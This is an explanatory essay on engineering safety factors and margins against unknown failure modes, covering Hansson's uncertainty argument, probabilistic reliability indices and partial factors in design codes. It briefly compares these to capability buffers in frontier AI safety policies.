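# Safety factors and engineering margins against unknown failure modes, and whether they can justify capability buffers for AI

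## What a safety factor is and what it covers

A safety factor measures how much stronger engineers make something than its expected use requires. Bridges, boilers, aircraft and lifting ropes have them, and toxicologists use them too when they divide a dose that did not harm laboratory animals to set an acceptable dose for people. Engineers want the extra strength partly because loads and materials vary. They also hope that a strong enough structure will survive a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, but people have long disagreed about how far that hope justifies a margin. Some think a margin is the rational response to ignorance, some think its size should come from calculated probabilities, and some think only testing and experience can deal with the unknown. The disagreement now matters outside engineering because some AI companies keep a margin below the level of capability at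 which they think a model becomes dangerous.

### Load, capacity and margin

Take a steel hanger that carries 100 units of weight and would break at 200. The 100 units are its load, meaning what it has to bear. The 200 are its capacity, the most it can bear before it fails. Dividing capacity by load gives a safety factor of 2, and subtracting load from capacity gives a margin, or reserve, of 100 units. With L for load and C for capacity:

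safety factor = C / L

margin = C − L = (safety factor − 1) × L

Load and capacity must be in the same units, which cancel out of the factor. *Factors of safety* (Dr. Drang, 2025), a structural engineer's account of the term, gives the example of a one-inch wire rope with a strength of 103,400 pounds and a load of 20,000 pounds. The factor is a little over 5, and it would be the same in newtons.

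Factors and margins behave differently when the load changes. If the hanger's load doubles to 200 units, a factor of 2 requires a capacity of 400, while a fixed margin of 100 units requires only 300. The philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson cites air traffic control as a field that normally uses fixed margins, since controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Engineers also sometimes state a factor in time, as the ratio of a part's estimated design life to its actual service life (Hansson 2006, *Safe Design*). A component designed to last forty years but retired after twenty has a factor of 2.

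### A separate factor for each way of failing

Engineers call each way a part can fail a failure mode, and most parts have several. Dr. Drang lists four for an ordinary horizontal beam. It can bend so far that it does not spring back (plastic deformation), it can twist and move sideways, a thin portion of it can buckle while the beam as a whole does not, or its bolts and welds can give way. Each failure mode begins at its own load, so the beam has a separate capacity and safety factor for each.

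A part can be strong against one failure mode and weak against another. Suppose the hanger carries 100 units and breaks at 200 under a steady pull, but cracks at 110 if the load is applied and removed a million times. This slow cracking under repeated loads is called fatigue. The safety factor is 2 against a simple break but 1.1 against fatigue, and the hanger is only as safe as the lower figure. For this reason, a design code may require one factor against plastic deformation and another against fatigue.

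Nobody can therefore calculate a factor against a failure mode that is missing from the list, because the engineer has no figure for its capacity. The hanger will still hold against that mode if the capacity happens to be above 100 units.

Even for a familiar part, the safety factor depends on which failure the engineer is considering. Stromeyer's *Factor of Safety* (1914) gives the example of a rivet with an average working stress of 4 tons per square inch that shears through at 20 tons. Engineers of the time would report a factor of 5. But Stromeyer pointed out that the stress is uneven and reaches twice the average at the centre of the rivet. If the steel starts to deform permanently at 8 tons, the centre is already at that limit. The same rivet therefore has a factor of 5 against breaking but a factor of 1, meaning no reserve, against permanent deformation.

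### Five purposes

Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson summarises them, expect a safety factor to compensate for five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw;
2. materials worse than the designer foresaw;
3. an imperfect theory of a failure mode that the designer did consider;
4. failure modes that may be unknown;
5. human error, for instance in the design or the calculations.

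Higher loads and worse materials are forms of variability, which people can measure and describe statistically. An office floor usually carries desks and a few people, but occasionally it carries a crowd or a room full of paper. The load on a water tank is easier to predict because the tank's volume limits how much water it can hold. An engineer who knows the load that closely can use a smaller factor for the same safety.

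Stromeyer used the scatter in test results to set the safety factor. He imagined a steel that gives way at 15 tons per square inch on average, subject to ten influences such as chemical composition, casting temperature and leftover strain, each of which changes the strength by one ton between its good state and its bad one. Ten influences with two states each make 1,024 combinations, and in only one of them are all ten bad, so that the steel gives way at 10 tons. He then compared three batches of nine test pieces. All three averaged 15 tons, but the results ran from 14 to 16 in one batch, from 13 to 17 in another and from 11 to 19 in the last. For the same chance of failure, about one in a thousand, he would trust the first batch to 12.5 tons, the second to 10 and the third to only 5. Dividing the average by these limits gives safety factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 3. An engineer who applied one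 customary factor to the average would have set the same limit for all three batches.

Structural engineers later built design methods on this kind of reasoning. Some of these methods account for the spread of both load and capacity with a reliability index, which is the mean difference between capacity and load divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* classes imperfect theory, unknown failure modes and human error as "(genuine) uncertainty", because they concern mistakes and gaps in what people know, for which nobody has frequency data. If the formula for stress in a rivet is wrong by a factor of two, better statistics on the steel will not reveal the error. Hansson also remarks that it is hard to see how anyone could adjust a calculation to allow for the chance that the calculation itself is wrong.

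The line between the two groups is not sharp. Test data on a material are often too few to show which of two standard statistical distributions its strength follows. Hansson's example is the gamma and lognormal distributions, which give similar probabilities for typical specimens but can give very different ones for very weak specimens, which are the ones that break. An engineer may therefore use a safety factor even where the problem is in principle one of variability, because there are too few data on the weakest specimens.

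The five-item list also describes what engineers intend a safety factor to cover, without showing that it does, and its coverage of human error is doubtful. A. W. Beeby, a professor, suggested in *The Structural Engineer* in 1999 that most structural failures result from errors and that changing the safety factor may not greatly change the risk. This is plausible because a designer who misplaces a decimal point is off by a factor of ten, and few structures have that much margin. Beeby put more emphasis on controlling the design and building process, and on robustness, which is roughly a structure's ability to take local damage without collapsing completely.

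### Unknown and underappreciated failures

Allan Benjamin, Homayoon Dezfuli and Chris Everett, who studied accident records for NASA, distinguish two kinds of surprising failure that people often call "unknown". An unknown failure mode is one that nobody had identified when the margin was set. An underappreciated risk is a failure mode that people knew about but judged far less likely, or far less severe, than it was.

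The Silver Bridge, which fell into the Ohio River in 1967, is an example of an unknown failure mode. It hung from chains of steel bars joined by pins, and one bar broke at a crack that corrosion and repeated loading had together opened over forty years. The US accident investigators at the NTSB found that when engineers designed the bridge in 1927, nobody knew that these processes occurred in that class of bridge material under the exposure normally found "in rural areas", according to the fuller wording on the West Virginia Department of Transportation's *Silver Bridge* page. The failure mode counts as unknown even if scientists had already seen corrosion cracking elsewhere, because nobody knew it could happen to that steel in that place.

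The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is an example of an underappreciated risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, recounts that the shuttle's makers already knew the rubber O-rings sealing its booster rockets could fail in the cold. They underestimated the danger, largely because earlier flights had gone well. Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. The paper puts this loss in the same class, since people knew before the accident that foam could damage the orbiter.

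The difference between underappreciated risks and unknown failure modes matters most when analysts calculate how safe a system is. The standard method for complex systems such as reactors and spacecraft is probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each, and add them up. An underappreciated risk is included in that sum with too low a probability, which a sceptical reviewer can find and challenge. An unknown failure mode is missing from the sum, however dangerous it is. Benjamin and colleagues group the two together to ask how far real risk exceeds calculated risk. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a record of surprises made up mostly of underappreciated risks is weaker evidence about unknown failure modes.

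### From extra strength to explicit factors

Builders have added spare strength to their work at least since antiquity, but explicit numerical safety factors are much more recent. Hansson traces the term, through the *Oxford English Dictionary*, to an 1858 textbook by the Scottish engineer W. J. M. Rankine, and reports that in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. Stromeyer believed instead that engineers had adopted the term early in the nineteenth century, when iron structures were new, to reassure the people who would have to use them. Both accounts may be right, if engineers used the term for decades before it appeared in a textbook.

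Early safety factors were large. Sir William Fairbairn, a leading builder in iron, seems to have advocated a factor of seven at one time, and Petroski's *An Engineer's Alphabet* (2011) gives factors of 6, 7, 8 or even more for railroad bridges of the mid-nineteenth century. Petroski's lowest factors, only slightly above 1, are for spacecraft, because extra metal adds to the weight that must be lifted. Hansson's encyclopedia entry describes the same tradeoff in trees. A thick trunk withstands storms better, but a tree that puts its growth into thickness may lose the competition for light to a taller, more slender neighbour. The choice of factor also depends on the consequences of failure. People accept pencil leads that snap, but they would not accept car tyres that burst as often.

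According to Stromeyer, "factor of safety" in the early days "merely meant 'measure of our ignorance'", when nobody could test materials properly and the mathematics was in its infancy. The nickname "factor of ignorance" is still in use. Stromeyer objected that a single figure combined several separate kinds of ignorance (about forces, formulas and flaws in the metal). He argued that engineers who dealt with each kind separately could reduce some of them and lower the factor to match.

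In the 1960s, structural engineers began to measure the uncertainty in loads and strengths and to give each its own factor. Under the American codes that Dr. Drang describes, designers typically multiply a building's own weight by 1.2 and the changeable load on its floors by 1.6, because the weight of furniture and people is harder to predict than the weight of concrete. They count only 90 percent of a steel beam's calculated strength in bending. If a beam carries 50 units of each kind of load, its calculated strength must be at least (1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 50) / 0.9, or about 156 units. Since the actual load is 100 units, this is equivalent to a traditional safety factor of about 1.56.

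The result looks more scientific than a round number, but some engineers remain uneasy about it. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), an article in *The Structural Engineer*, notes that it is odd to compute loads and stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add 50 to 100 percent for safety. It asks how much of the practice is science and how much is "black art".

### The comparison with AI

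AI developers have begun to use similar reserves. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards; *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found such thresholds in the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because a model might cross a threshold between rounds of tests, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to be reached earlier, and calls the gap a "safety buffer". In this report, a capability buffer is the distance between the level at which a developer must act and the threshold itself. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models, asks for a "safety margin" that allows for later gains in ability, for safeguards that people get around, and for weak elicitation, meaning tests that failed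 to bring out the most a model can do. These are all problems already identified. Engineers expect a safety factor to help with unidentified problems too, and AI may well have some. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) list many sources of risk in general-purpose AI and warn that the list is not exhaustive. In the steel hanger example, the model's ability corresponds to the load and the threshold to the capacity. The hanger's load and capacity are both weights, but ability has no agreed unit. The nearest substitute is effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and data.

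## The case for margins where probabilities are unknown

Hansson's defence of margins begins with the dangers that test results like Stromeyer's cannot measure: unknown failure modes, mistakes in theory and human error. He developed it at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, partly with Niklas Möller, Jonas Clausen and Neelke Doorn, and Clausen later analysed the logic of safety factors with John Cantwell. Hansson's argument has four steps:

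1. Safety means protection against dangers of unknown probability as well as those of known probability.
2. Any complex design has some dangers to which nobody can give a meaningful probability, including some that nobody has identified.
3. A reserve can prevent or limit harm from causes that nobody has named.
4. Engineers therefore have a reason to keep a reserve even when the calculated probability of failure is very low.

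### Roulette tables and jungles

In decision theory, a choice is "under risk" if the person making it knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and "under uncertainty" if not. A bet at a fair roulette table is under risk. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, contrasts such a bet with an explorer's decision to enter an unvisited part of the jungle. The explorer knows about tigers and snakes but can only guess how likely they are to attack, and the jungle probably contains other dangerous species that nobody has heard of. Hansson thinks decisions about new technology resemble the explorer's more than the gambler's. He calls the habit of analysing them as if they were roulette bets the "tuxedo syndrome".

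In *Safe Design*, Hansson rejects defining safety as only the opposite of risk in the technical sense, because a design would then count as safe once its calculated probability of failure was low enough, regardless of what the calculation left out. Even good records of how often a component fails do not establish that the same rate will hold in a new setting.

Often there are no good records for estimating how likely a failure is. Crash statistics can show how often airbags fail in an existing car, but not in a new model with a different design. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. Analysts can instead calculate the probability from the chain of events that would lead to an accident, but Hansson shows how easily this goes wrong. Suppose an accident happens only if two safety valves both fail, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing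 in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 250,000. But one careless maintenance crew may have damaged both valves, or both may fail in the same extreme heat. If the second valve fails in even a tenth of the cases where the first one does, the chance of both failing is 1 in 5,000, fifty times higher. Hansson believes nobody can find all such connections in practice. People also change their behaviour in response to a design. Some drivers have driven faster or braked later in cars with better brakes.

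The experts who make the estimate may also be wrong. Hansson imagines a panel that puts the chance of a new medical microbe mutating into a dangerous one at 1 in 100 million. Officials may have more reason to worry that this figure is wrong than to worry about a risk that small. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the panel missed something important, and that the microbe would then have a 1 in 100 chance of becoming dangerous. The possibility of error adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the panel's figure.

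### Protection against causes that nobody has named

A reserve of strength can protect a structure even when the engineer does not know what might weaken it. Suppose a hanger carries a load of 100 units and an unsuspected process removes 40 percent of its strength. With a safety factor of 2, the hanger's capacity falls from 200 to 120 units and it still holds, but with a factor of 1.5, its capacity falls from 150 to 90 and it breaks.

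Hansson's examples are mostly of other kinds of protection. A factory fire may seem so unlikely that sprinklers look uneconomical, but he thinks it may still be a good idea to install them, because the estimate could have omitted a way for a fire to start. In *Safe Design*, Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per expected life saved. The same money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

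These examples support protection against unknown causes better than they support extra strength. Lifeboats are useful in almost any slow sinking, and sprinklers in most fires, whatever the cause. Extra strength helps only if strength can resist the unknown process, and only if the reserve is large enough. A hanger that is twice as thick will still fall if its hook pulls out of the ceiling. So the third step of the argument shows that a margin can help against an unknown failure mode, but not how often it does.

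### The same reasoning in other safety practices

Hansson lists safety factors as one of four practices common across engineering, and he thinks all four make more sense once engineers take uncertainty into account. Another is inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, engineers prefer fireproof materials to flammable ones that someone has to keep cool, because nobody has to foresee every source of a spark in a building that can't burn.

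Negative feedback makes a system shut itself down when a part fails or the operator loses control. A safety valve on a steam boiler opens when the pressure gets too high, whether the cause is a blocked pipe, a distracted operator or something nobody expected. A "dead man's handle" stops a train if the driver lets go.

The remaining practice is to use several independent barriers, so that if one fails the next is still intact. Under the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, engineers will seal the waste in copper canisters, surround these with bentonite clay and bury them deep in rock chosen to slow any leak. Hansson says the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment would not require all these barriers, but he justifies them by the possibility that the copper will fail for a reason missing from the calculations. His example of the opposite policy is the Titanic, which had sixteen compartments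 in its hull and could float with four of them flooded. People therefore believed it was unsinkable and gave it lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

The pattern extends beyond these four practices. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, "safe fail" and procedural safeguards. They found that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain important aspects of these methods. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* makes the stronger claim that many safety measures exist to limit the damage from possible unknown sources of failure.

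This is a good argument against rejecting safety factors merely because they have no probability attached, since the same objection would rule out many other respected practices. It is weaker as evidence that these practices are worth their cost. Engineers could all be overspending in the same way, and if one event can disable every barrier, the barriers have the same weakness as the two valves.

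### What probability calculations can still do

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, concluded that engineers need both safety factors and probabilistic risk assessment. They consider probabilistic assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how well safety measures work. In most applications, however, they think there is too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

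A risk assessment can be a good guide to priorities even when its total is unreliable. Suppose analysts list every accident sequence they can think of for a plant, and the probabilities add up to 10 in a million per year. One upgrade would reduce that to 8 and another, at the same price, to 4. Sequences that nobody listed might add 1 in a million or 100 in a million, so the plant's true risk is unknown. The second upgrade is still the better purchase, as long as neither upgrade affects the unlisted sequences. Drawing up the list also exposes weak points that engineers can fix.

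Whether probability calculations could in principle cover every uncertainty depends on what counts as a "meaningful" probability. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they can assign one to anything, including the existence of an unknown failure mode. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, writes that the Bayesian approach should in principle handle all the uncertainties, but that engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it, including robustness design and quality assurance. This supports Doorn and Hansson's view that calculations need a supplement in practice, but it does not show that the supplement has to be a safety factor. Beeby also preferred robustness and better control of the design process to larger factors.

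### Safe enough

Classical decision theory has no special place for margins. The rational choice is the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV(A) = Pr(o₁) × V(o₁) + Pr(o₂) × V(o₂) + …

Here A is the action, and o₁, o₂, … are its possible outcomes. The engineer should buy stronger steel if this calculation shows it is worth its price. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) ask how a rule of thumb such as "use a factor of 2" can be a good substitute for the calculation.

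Their answer relies on the difference between a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes a choice correct, and a decision method, which is a procedure for reaching a choice. Many philosophers accept maximum expected value as the criterion but admit that it is often a bad method. For example, some drivers follow a rule of staying at least three seconds behind the car in front. A driver who tried to work out the expected value of each possible distance would take attention off the road. Clausen and Cantwell think safety factor rules are also decision methods, each suited to a particular kind of task. On this view, an engineer can use a safety factor without believing that expected value is the wrong standard.

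They also compare safety factor rules with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Satisficing has a serious problem as a criterion of rightness, because it is hard to see why it would be rational to knowingly choose an option that is worse, all things considered. It is easier to defend as a rule for when to stop searching, especially if it applies to one quality at a time. Once a drug is safe enough, its makers can stop looking for a safer one and work on making it cheaper. Similarly, once a beam meets the required safety factor, the designer can turn to cost, weight or appearance. This approach suits cases where people find it hard to weigh lives against money on a single scale.

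Deciding what is safe enough still requires both facts and values. Clausen and Cantwell show this by asking why drivers keep a three-second gap rather than a shorter or longer one. Two seconds would probably leave too little time for people with slow reactions. Four seconds would be safer, but three is already safe enough and drivers also care about travel time. A rule of 2.9999 seconds would be too hard to use. The choice of three therefore reflects facts about reaction times and brakes, as well as a judgement about how much travel time to give up for safety. The number came mainly from practice, and nobody derived it by maximising expected value.

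The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a less demanding theory, in which people may hold a set of probabilities instead of one probability for each outcome, and a set of ways to value the outcomes. They first keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one combination from the two sets. If more than one option remains, they choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest.

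Suppose that strengthening a hanger costs 1 unit of money and would certainly prevent a collapse that would cost 1,000. An engineer can say only that the probability of collapse without the extra strength is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Leaving the hanger alone then has an expected cost between 0.1 and 10 units, compared with 1 for strengthening it, so neither option can be ruled out. The engineer should strengthen the hanger, because the worst expected cost is then 1 rather than 10. Under classical theory, the engineer would have to settle on a single probability, and the answer would depend on whether it was above or below 1 in 1,000.

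Defenders of margins can use Levi's theory, which is a criterion of rightness, to show that a person can have a reason to add a margin without being able to name a single probability of failure. A rule of thumb cannot show this. Clausen and Cantwell do not claim that existing safety factors were derived from Levi's theory.

### Does every factor hide a probability?

Many engineers would reply that a designer who picks a safety factor without calculating the probability of failure has still accepted some probability, but does not know what it is. According to *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, the probability of failure is the only rational quantitative measure of safety.

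In the unsinkable ship example, the calculated probability of sinking implies that lifeboats cost at least $1 billion per life saved. If society is willing to spend $10 million to save a life, the lifeboats are worth buying only if the ship is at least a hundred times more likely to sink than the analysis found. An engineer who accepts the $10 million figure and still fits the lifeboats is acting as if the ship were that likely to sink. The microbe example is similar, because the simplest way to explain why expert error matters is to assign it a probability.

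Clausen and Cantwell accept much of this, since they hold that safety factors encode probabilities and values. But the ship example gives only a lower limit on the risk that the decision-maker believes in. Someone who fits the lifeboats might believe that the true risk is two hundred times the calculated one, or ten thousand times, or might have no single estimate at all, as in Levi's theory. Also, a probability inferred from a decision afterwards cannot have guided that decision.

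These replies show that engineers can choose a margin without a precise probability, but not that they can ignore the probabilities their choices imply. If one choice makes sense only when analysts underestimate risk a hundredfold, and another only when they are nearly always right, the engineer should be able to explain the difference. Otherwise the engineer may be spending money in the wrong place. Levi's theory has a milder form of the same difficulty. In the hanger example, the case for extra strength depends on the top of the range being above 1 in 1,000, and someone has to judge where the top is.

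*Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969), published when structural engineers were first measuring uncertainty, offers a compromise. It combines an allowable level of risk with a separate "uncertainty factor" for incomplete information and imperfect knowledge. Engineers can then calculate what they have data for and make an explicit judgement about the rest. Giving that judgement its own number makes it easier to criticise, although engineers still need a basis for choosing the number.

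### Why 2 and not 20?

The defenders have a harder time justifying the size of the margin. If a safety factor is needed because nobody knows what might go wrong, the same reason seems to support a factor of 2, 3 or 20. Levi's theory does not solve this. Suppose a hanger with a factor of 2 costs nothing extra, a factor of 3 costs 1 unit more and a factor of 20 costs 100 units more. A collapse again costs 1,000. The engineer suspects that some unknown process could weaken the steel but has no idea how likely that is, so the set contains every probability from 0 to 1. The table gives the worst expected cost of each hanger under three assumptions about how much weakening is possible.

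| Most the unknown process could weaken the steel | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 20 | Levi's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a third of its strength | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 3 |
| To a twentieth of its strength | 1,000 | 1,001 | 100 | 20 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,100 | 2 |

The recommended factor differs across the three rows, even though the engineer is equally ignorant of the probability in each. If the weakening has no limit, the worst case is that every hanger falls, so the cheapest is best under the theory. The recommendation therefore depends on an assumption about how severe an unknown failure mode could be, and the engineer cannot derive that assumption from ignorance of the probability.

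A larger safety factor is not always safer. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, count "countervailing risks" among the problems that engineers and toxicologists share. These are dangers that a safety measure creates or increases. A much heavier hanger, for example, puts more weight on the beam above it.

Defenders of safety factors do not claim that ignorance of the probabilities determines how large a factor should be. In Hansson's entry *Safety Factors*, the factor is a way to implement a balance between safety and cost that people have already chosen. That description is fair, but it leaves open how to choose the balance when nobody knows how much safety a given factor provides.

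Clausen and Cantwell suggest that experience can partly make up for unknown probabilities. Engineers have changed some safety factors gradually over many years, presumably in response to accidents and new research. Clausen and Cantwell compare this to a blindfolded person looking for the highest point in a hilly landscape by feeling which way the ground slopes. The person may end up somewhere high without being able to explain the route. Similarly, a long-used factor may rest on good reasons that everyone has forgotten, so a new statistical study does not automatically justify changing it. Clausen and Cantwell say they do not know how good the new data would have to be to justify a change.

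Clausen and Cantwell also use an invented example to show that a customary factor can allow doses that the evidence doesn't show to be safe. Researchers give a chemical to rats and see no blindness at doses up to 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The customary rule is to divide by 10 to allow for differences between rats and people, so a dose below 0.4 counts as safe. Statistically, the highest harmless dose for rats is probably between 2 and 7.3, and people could be anywhere from 13 times as sensitive as rats to less than a quarter as sensitive. Together, these ranges put the highest harmless dose for people between about 0.15 and 33, with at least 90 percent confidence. A dose of 0.3 is therefore safe under the customary rule but might be twice what people can tolerate. Clausen and Cantwell add that better information can justify a larger factor, for instance if it shows that people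 are unusually sensitive to the substance.

They say such rules are used partly because a regulator often cannot wait for complete data before ruling on a chemical, so it has to guess in some systematic way. This is a good reason to have a rule, and having one makes decisions easier to review, but it is not a reason to choose one number over another. Clausen and Cantwell conclude that any finding of "sufficiently safe" under such a rule is provisional.

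Hansson comes closest to a general answer with four criteria for when people should take unknown dangers seriously. He needs some limit because almost any decision could have disastrous effects that nobody foresees, and because excessive caution has costs. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might replace all the natural water on Earth. Polywater turned out not to exist, but if scientists had heeded the warning, they might never have done the experiments that showed this. Hansson's criteria are:

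- **Asymmetry.** One option involves much more uncertainty than the other. Releasing a new species of earthworm is more uncertain than not releasing it, whereas a new bridge between Sweden and Denmark is no more likely to lead to a nuclear war by some unforeseeable route than a decision not to build it.
- **Novelty.** Unknown dangers come mainly from new and untested things. Physicists dismissed fears that powerful particle accelerators would destroy the Earth because particles from space already strike it with as much energy or more.
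- **Limits in space and time.** An unknown effect matters less if it cannot spread far or last long.
- **Interference with complex systems in balance.** People may be unable to restore an ecosystem or the atmosphere after a large disturbance.

These are sensible grounds for deciding where to have a margin, and they would rule out some frivolous appeals to the unknown. But Hansson describes them as informal aids to judgement, and they don't show how to convert novelty or irreversibility into a safety factor. New technologies also need the most caution by these criteria, but engineers have had the least time to find a suitable factor for them through experience.

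## The case for deriving margins from probabilities

Many structural engineers would calculate the size of a margin. They estimate how likely a structure is to fail, decide what probability of failure is acceptable, and add enough strength to reach it. The engineer Alfred Freudenthal argued for this approach from the 1940s onwards. His *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure* (1956) outlines how to work out safety factors from the expected variation in loads and strengths and from economic considerations. Freudenthal, Garretts and Shinozuka later summarised work done up to 1965 by an American Society of Civil Engineers committee, which related the probability of failure to the conventional safety factor.

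Engineers who favor deriving margins from probabilities argue that nobody can tell from a safety factor alone how likely a structure is to fail. The safety factor is the ratio of capacity to load, and both vary, so *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats it as a statistical distribution instead of a single number.

The British safety factor for reinforcing steel is an example of what they wanted to replace. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, recounts that early twentieth-century engineers used a factor of 2.0. In 1939, when steel was short, the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.6 for parts that bend and 1.8 for parts under a straight pull. Engineers later judged these lower factors reasonable and, after the war, adopted a single factor of 1.7. Nobody can work out from these numbers alone how much the risk rose in 1939 or whether the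 saving in steel was worth it.

### The reliability index

Suppose that a hanger's capacity C and load L vary independently, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Write μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. The margin M = C − L then also follows a normal distribution, with

mean: μ_M = μ_C − μ_L

standard deviation: σ_M = √(σ_C² + σ_L²)

The hanger fails when M falls below zero. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the mean margin and zero:

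β = μ_M / σ_M = (μ_C − μ_L) / √(σ_C² + σ_L²)

probability of failure = Φ(−β)

Here Φ(−β) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean, so a larger index means a safer hanger. The table compares two designs with the same means but different amounts of variation.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean capacity | 200 | 200 |
| Mean load | 100 | 100 |
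| Safety factor | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of capacity | 20 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of load | 20 | 30 |
| Standard deviation of margin | 28.3 | 58.3 |
| Reliability index | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Probability of failure | about 0.0002 | about 0.04 |

Both designs have a safety factor of 2, but the second is about 200 times more likely to fail.

The index also shows that engineers can make a structure safer without making it stronger. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, notes that steelmakers can reduce the variation in steel by more closely controlling its chemical composition and rolling. If this cut the standard deviation of Design 2's capacity from 50 to 20, the index would rise to 2.8 and the probability of failure would drop to about 0.003, with no extra steel.

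Designing for the worst case avoids the need for probabilities, but it can be very wasteful. Thoft-Christensen imagines a column that supports six floors, each of which carries its maximum load 1 percent of the time. If the floor loads change every hour and are independent, the chance that all six reach their maximum together at some point in fifty years is about one in a million. The extra steel required to support that combined load would almost certainly never be needed. This estimate depends on independence, though, and a public event that fills every floor at once would make the worst case far more likely.

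Very small probabilities also depend on the assumed shape of the distributions, as Hansson's comparison of the gamma and lognormal showed for weak specimens. If load and capacity in Design 1 keep their means and standard deviations but follow lognormal distributions, the probability of failure is about 0.0007 instead of 0.0002.

### Partial factors

Few designers calculate an index for every beam. The people who write design codes do the calculation in advance and give designers a partial factor for each main source of uncertainty. The 1.2 and 1.6 in the American codes are partial factors for two kinds of load.

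Vrouwenvelder describes a simple way to derive them. The code writer first finds the combination of load and capacity at which failure is most likely to occur:

design capacity = μ_C − β × σ_C² / σ_M

design load = μ_L + β × σ_L² / σ_M

In Design 1 both equal 150, so the hanger is most likely to fail when the load is 50 units above its mean and the capacity is 50 below. The code then relates these values to figures that a designer can look up. For strength, codes commonly use a value that 95 percent of specimens exceed, which is about 167 here. For load, the mean of 100 is sufficient. The partial factors are therefore 150 / 100 = 1.5 for load and 167 / 150 = 1.11 for strength. A designer multiplies 100 by 1.5, divides 167 by 1.11, and checks that the resulting strength is at least as large as the resulting load. This check gives the hanger an index of 3.5 without requiring the designer to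 work with probabilities.

If capacity and load vary as much as in Design 2, the mean capacity must rise to about 306 to reach the same index, assuming its standard deviation stays at 50. The load factor is almost unchanged at 1.55, but the strength factor rises to 1.45 because strength is now the larger source of uncertainty.

Partial factors also prevent a mistake that a single factor allows when two loads oppose each other. Thoft-Christensen's example is a column on the windward side of a tall building, where gravity pushes down and wind pulls up. Suppose the gravity force is 100 units and the wind force is 90, leaving 10 units of compression. A designer who doubles this net force will design the column for 20 units of compression. But if the wind force is 20 percent greater than expected, it reaches 108 units and puts the column in tension, which it wasn't designed for.

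A code uses the same few factors for many kinds of structure, so it cannot give them all the same reliability index. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, tested the new European design rules on 810 cases covering nine combinations of material and failure mode. Under one of the three formulas that countries may choose, the average index was 3.74 over fifty years, close to the target of 3.8. Individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 300,000. The main reason is that the rules apply a factor of 1.5 to wind, snow and floor loads, although some of these are much less predictable than others. When Köhler and colleagues gave each load its own factor (1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for floor loads) and lowered the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19, the standard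 deviation of the index fell from 0.46 to 0.24. They describe these factors as preliminary.

### Where the target comes from

Someone must choose a target before the calculation can give a margin. The European target of 3.8 allows a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 over fifty years. Vrouwenvelder reports that the target is 4.3 where failure would have severe consequences and 3.3 where the consequences would be minor.

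Code writers have mostly taken such targets from existing practice. According to Teichgräber, they typically calculate the reliability of structures designed under the current rules and use the average as the target for the new rules. Thoft-Christensen recommends this method if even the least reliable component designed under the current rules has performed well in service. He admits that this can be hard to check, since those rules may be recent and many structures have never carried their full design load.

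Even the choice of average matters. Suppose half of all beams have an index of 3 and half have an index of 5. The average index is 4, which corresponds to about 3 failures in 100,000. But the average probability of failure is about 70 in 100,000, which corresponds to an index of 3.2. A code writer who averages probabilities will accept about twenty times as many failures as one who averages indices. Thoft-Christensen prefers to average probabilities because it makes the new code more economical, but warns that the least reliable components must not be too weak.

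This procedure carries earlier engineers' judgement into the new code. If they were too cautious on average, the new code will also require too much strength on average. The calculation mainly leads code writers to move strength from components that exceed the target to those that fall short of it.

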